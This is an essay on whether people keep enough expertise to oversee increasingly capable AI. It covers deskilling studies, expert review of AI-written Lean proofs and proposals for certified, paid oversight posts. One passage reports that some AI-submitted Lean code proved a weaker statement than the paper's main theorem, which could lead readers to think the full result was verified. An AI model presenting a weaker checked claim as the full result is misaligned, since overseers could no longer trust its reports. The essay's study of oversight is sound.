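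The danger is that people stop studying when AI becomes more capable and don't start again even if it is made less capable. In an example with invented numbers, the stock of general knowledge starts at 100. It loses 10% a year and gains 10 points in any year when people study, so it stays at 100 while they do. People study only if the stock, multiplied by the share of their case that AI leaves unsolved, is above 30. When AI solves half of each case, this product is 50 and they study. When AI solves 80%, it is 20 and they stop. After five years without study, the stock is down to 59. Even if AI then went back to solving only half of each case, the product would be just under 30, so people still wouldn't study.

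In the full model, this collapse happens only if AI is accurate and people's effort responds strongly to it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, objects that nobody has measured that response and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The second objection is stronger now that AI proves open conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates new knowledge, and find that some general knowledge then survives the collapse. But overseeing AI requires people who understand this knowledge, and their number could fall even as more results are published.

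### Skill after AI help

The most direct evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software to spot adenomas. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

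*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody assigned patients at random, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas, especially if doctors used the software on the patients they were most worried about. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they were used to prompts, and that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

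Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained conventionally. The software may have taught them what to look for. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

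A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence about learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half were randomly assigned to have an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

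The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer would need most to check an AI's code. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may also have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after one short session, so it doesn't measure the effects over a career.

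*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that used teachers' notes to give hints without giving the answer, and some without AI.

During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. In the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as that group. Withholding answers, as the tutor did, therefore prevented most of the harm, but pupils with the tutor didn't learn measurably more despite their much better practice scores. An employer who judged trainees by their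 work with AI would have ranked these groups wrongly.

None of these experiments tested whether people could find an AI's mistakes. They measured unaided work, which is only part of that ability.

### What experts checked in 2026

When machines can solve problems better than people, experts increasingly check whether the machine has solved the right problem. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how the committee examined the proof before making it public.

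In early November, the committee was comparing the definitions in the Lean code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. It didn't need to look for a faulty step. Its members found two problems that a proof checker would have missed. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relied on. The members wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

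Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this false statement as well formed, but would not accept a proof of it. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, because Lean can accept both the statement and its proof.

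Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did. In one case, the claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw only that the code passed could easily think it proved the whole result.

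Physicists testing an AI system found that some of its apparent errors were their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave several AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90% right. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the researchers then showed Astra the specialists' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's answer was that the mistakes were in the specialists' solutions. The specialists checked and corrected their work, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50.

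These specialists could still judge an argument about their own calculation once someone pointed to the disputed step, but their answers were a much less reliable standard for checking other results. Always accepting the human answer would have marked several correct results as errors, so an overseer needs time to redo the work when their answer differs from the AI's.

The mistakes also became harder to see as the systems improved. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, an error an expert could spot. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors, such as taking the starting data from a related paper instead of the question. A second opinion from another model would not have helped with Astra either, because in the runs with web access, Astra solved every problem that any other model solved.

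### Could checking need fewer experts?

The best argument that it could is that machines now do the part of checking that used to take the most time. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, far more than a referee could read, but a large enough computer can verify it. Experts then need to read only the statement and its definitions. For a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, that means about 5,600 lines out of more than 250,000. AI can also point experts to likely mistakes. The physicist Andreas Karch told Kagan-Kans that he sends Astra one of his old papers a day, and that it returns comments on almost every one.

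If checking a result takes a fiftieth as much reading, the same number of experts can check many more results. But they may not do even this smaller amount of checking. In November 2026, the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. The strongest evidence that the program had stated the theorem correctly was that the program could prove it.

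Most work also has no formal statement to check. A hospital can't write down in Lean what counts as good treatment, and a doctor who uses a second AI to check the first has to know when both might make the same mistake. Proof checkers should greatly reduce the number of experts needed in mathematics and in software with precise specifications, but help much less elsewhere. The remaining experts will need deep knowledge, because a slightly weak definition is harder to notice than a wrong sum.

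### Whether chess is a good precedent

People who expect expertise to last can point out that chess kept its experts even after engines surpassed them. There are more strong tournament players now than in the 1990s, and juniors improved faster once they had strong programs at home. Few of these players needed a job in chess to make the effort worthwhile. Many people are just as curious about physics or mathematics, and AI gives them expert help at any hour, however many questions they ask. Oversight may also need only a few of the very best people, as with the Yang–Mills committee, which had five members.

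The opposing argument is that chess was able to keep its experts because nobody needs good chess moves outside the game. A federation can ban engines without hurting anyone, but a hospital that banned a better detector would miss cancers. Employers therefore have to let the machine do the work that used to pay for training. The decompilation volunteers are more like these employees than chess players are, because other people wanted their finished code, and their website closed soon after AI could produce such code.

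This second argument is more convincing about paid training. It doesn't show that people will stop learning subjects they enjoy and can study at home. A teenager can learn number theory with a laptop, much as a young chess player learns from Stockfish, but learning to perform colonoscopies requires access to patients. The risk to oversight is therefore greatest for skills that people can learn only with access to patients, clients or expensive equipment, when most of that access comes with a junior job.

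Even in theoretical physics, however, AI has removed a step in the usual training. Chandra and colleagues say some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects, because a beginner could learn the methods and get an original result. They now consider such problems unsuitable unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice. A student who shares Lee Sedol's ambition to discover something new may find a practice project less appealing.

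### What might keep experts in training

Rationing help has the best experimental support. Holding back answers protected learning among the Turkish pupils, and chess students without a help button improved about twice as much as those with one. But rationing slows the work, so a firm under pressure will be tempted to give trainees full access. Trainees may also get around the limits by using a phone. Rationing should work best where the trainee's output doesn't matter, as in a course or a simulator.

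Acemoglu and colleagues' model leads to a much broader form of rationing, which the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In the invented example above, one year without AI would be enough to get people studying again and raise the stock from 59 to 63. They would then keep studying even with AI solving half of each case. The real numbers are unknown, and a cap would make advice worse for everyone, including patients who will never train as doctors. According to the critique of the model, the proposal is also politically infeasible. Limiting help for trainees alone would protect much of the learning and do far less harm.

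The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that experts can keep their skills just by switching the software off now and then. In the three months after the software was introduced, the 19 endoscopists still did an average of 34 examinations each without it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, that much practice didn't prevent it. They may have needed feedback as well, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. A better exercise might be for doctors to mark what they see on a recorded examination before the software shows its findings. Researchers could randomly assign some doctors to do this every week and compare their unaided detection with that of the other doctors after a year.

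*AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) suggests that such training could be considered complete when the person can find tasks that the AI can't do, predict what the AI will produce, or answer every question it asks. Finding such tasks will become impossible in some fields as AI improves. Prediction seems more useful for oversight, because someone who knows what a system normally does is more likely to notice when it does something odd.

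Certifying professionals on unaided work would give them something like a chess rating, a public measure of what they can do without a machine. It would help employers recognise good checkers, and might motivate people who care about rank. A certificate for overseers should also test whether they can find errors planted in AI output, because an ordinary exam would only test whether they can do the work themselves. With 50 planted errors, the score of someone who finds 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify people who approve everything, but not to rank good checkers. The exam should also include sound work, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

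A certificate alone could make employers even less willing to train people, because rivals could see whom to hire away. It gives workers more reason to pay for their own training, but only if there is a job for them afterwards.

Paid oversight posts would supply that job, and no other remedy here directly replaces the income a better machine takes away. A regulator could require them, and a levy on AI companies could fund them, so that no single employer had to pay to prevent losses to everyone else. Planted errors would help here too, because a checker who meets one real error in 1,000 jobs will struggle to stay alert. The funder should be independent of the company under review. The Yang–Mills committee was criticized for withholding OpenAI's material while checking it, and has since said that the physics community, not the committee, should set the policy on such delays.

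An oversight body would need to train new experts as well as employ existing ones, because the existing ones will retire. If it has 1,000 posts and people hold them for 30 years, it needs about 33 new experts a year. If each takes ten years to train, it must support about 330 trainees at any time, and more if some drop out. Much of the trainees' work, such as redoing physics calculations that Astra completes for less than $3 each, would have no commercial value.
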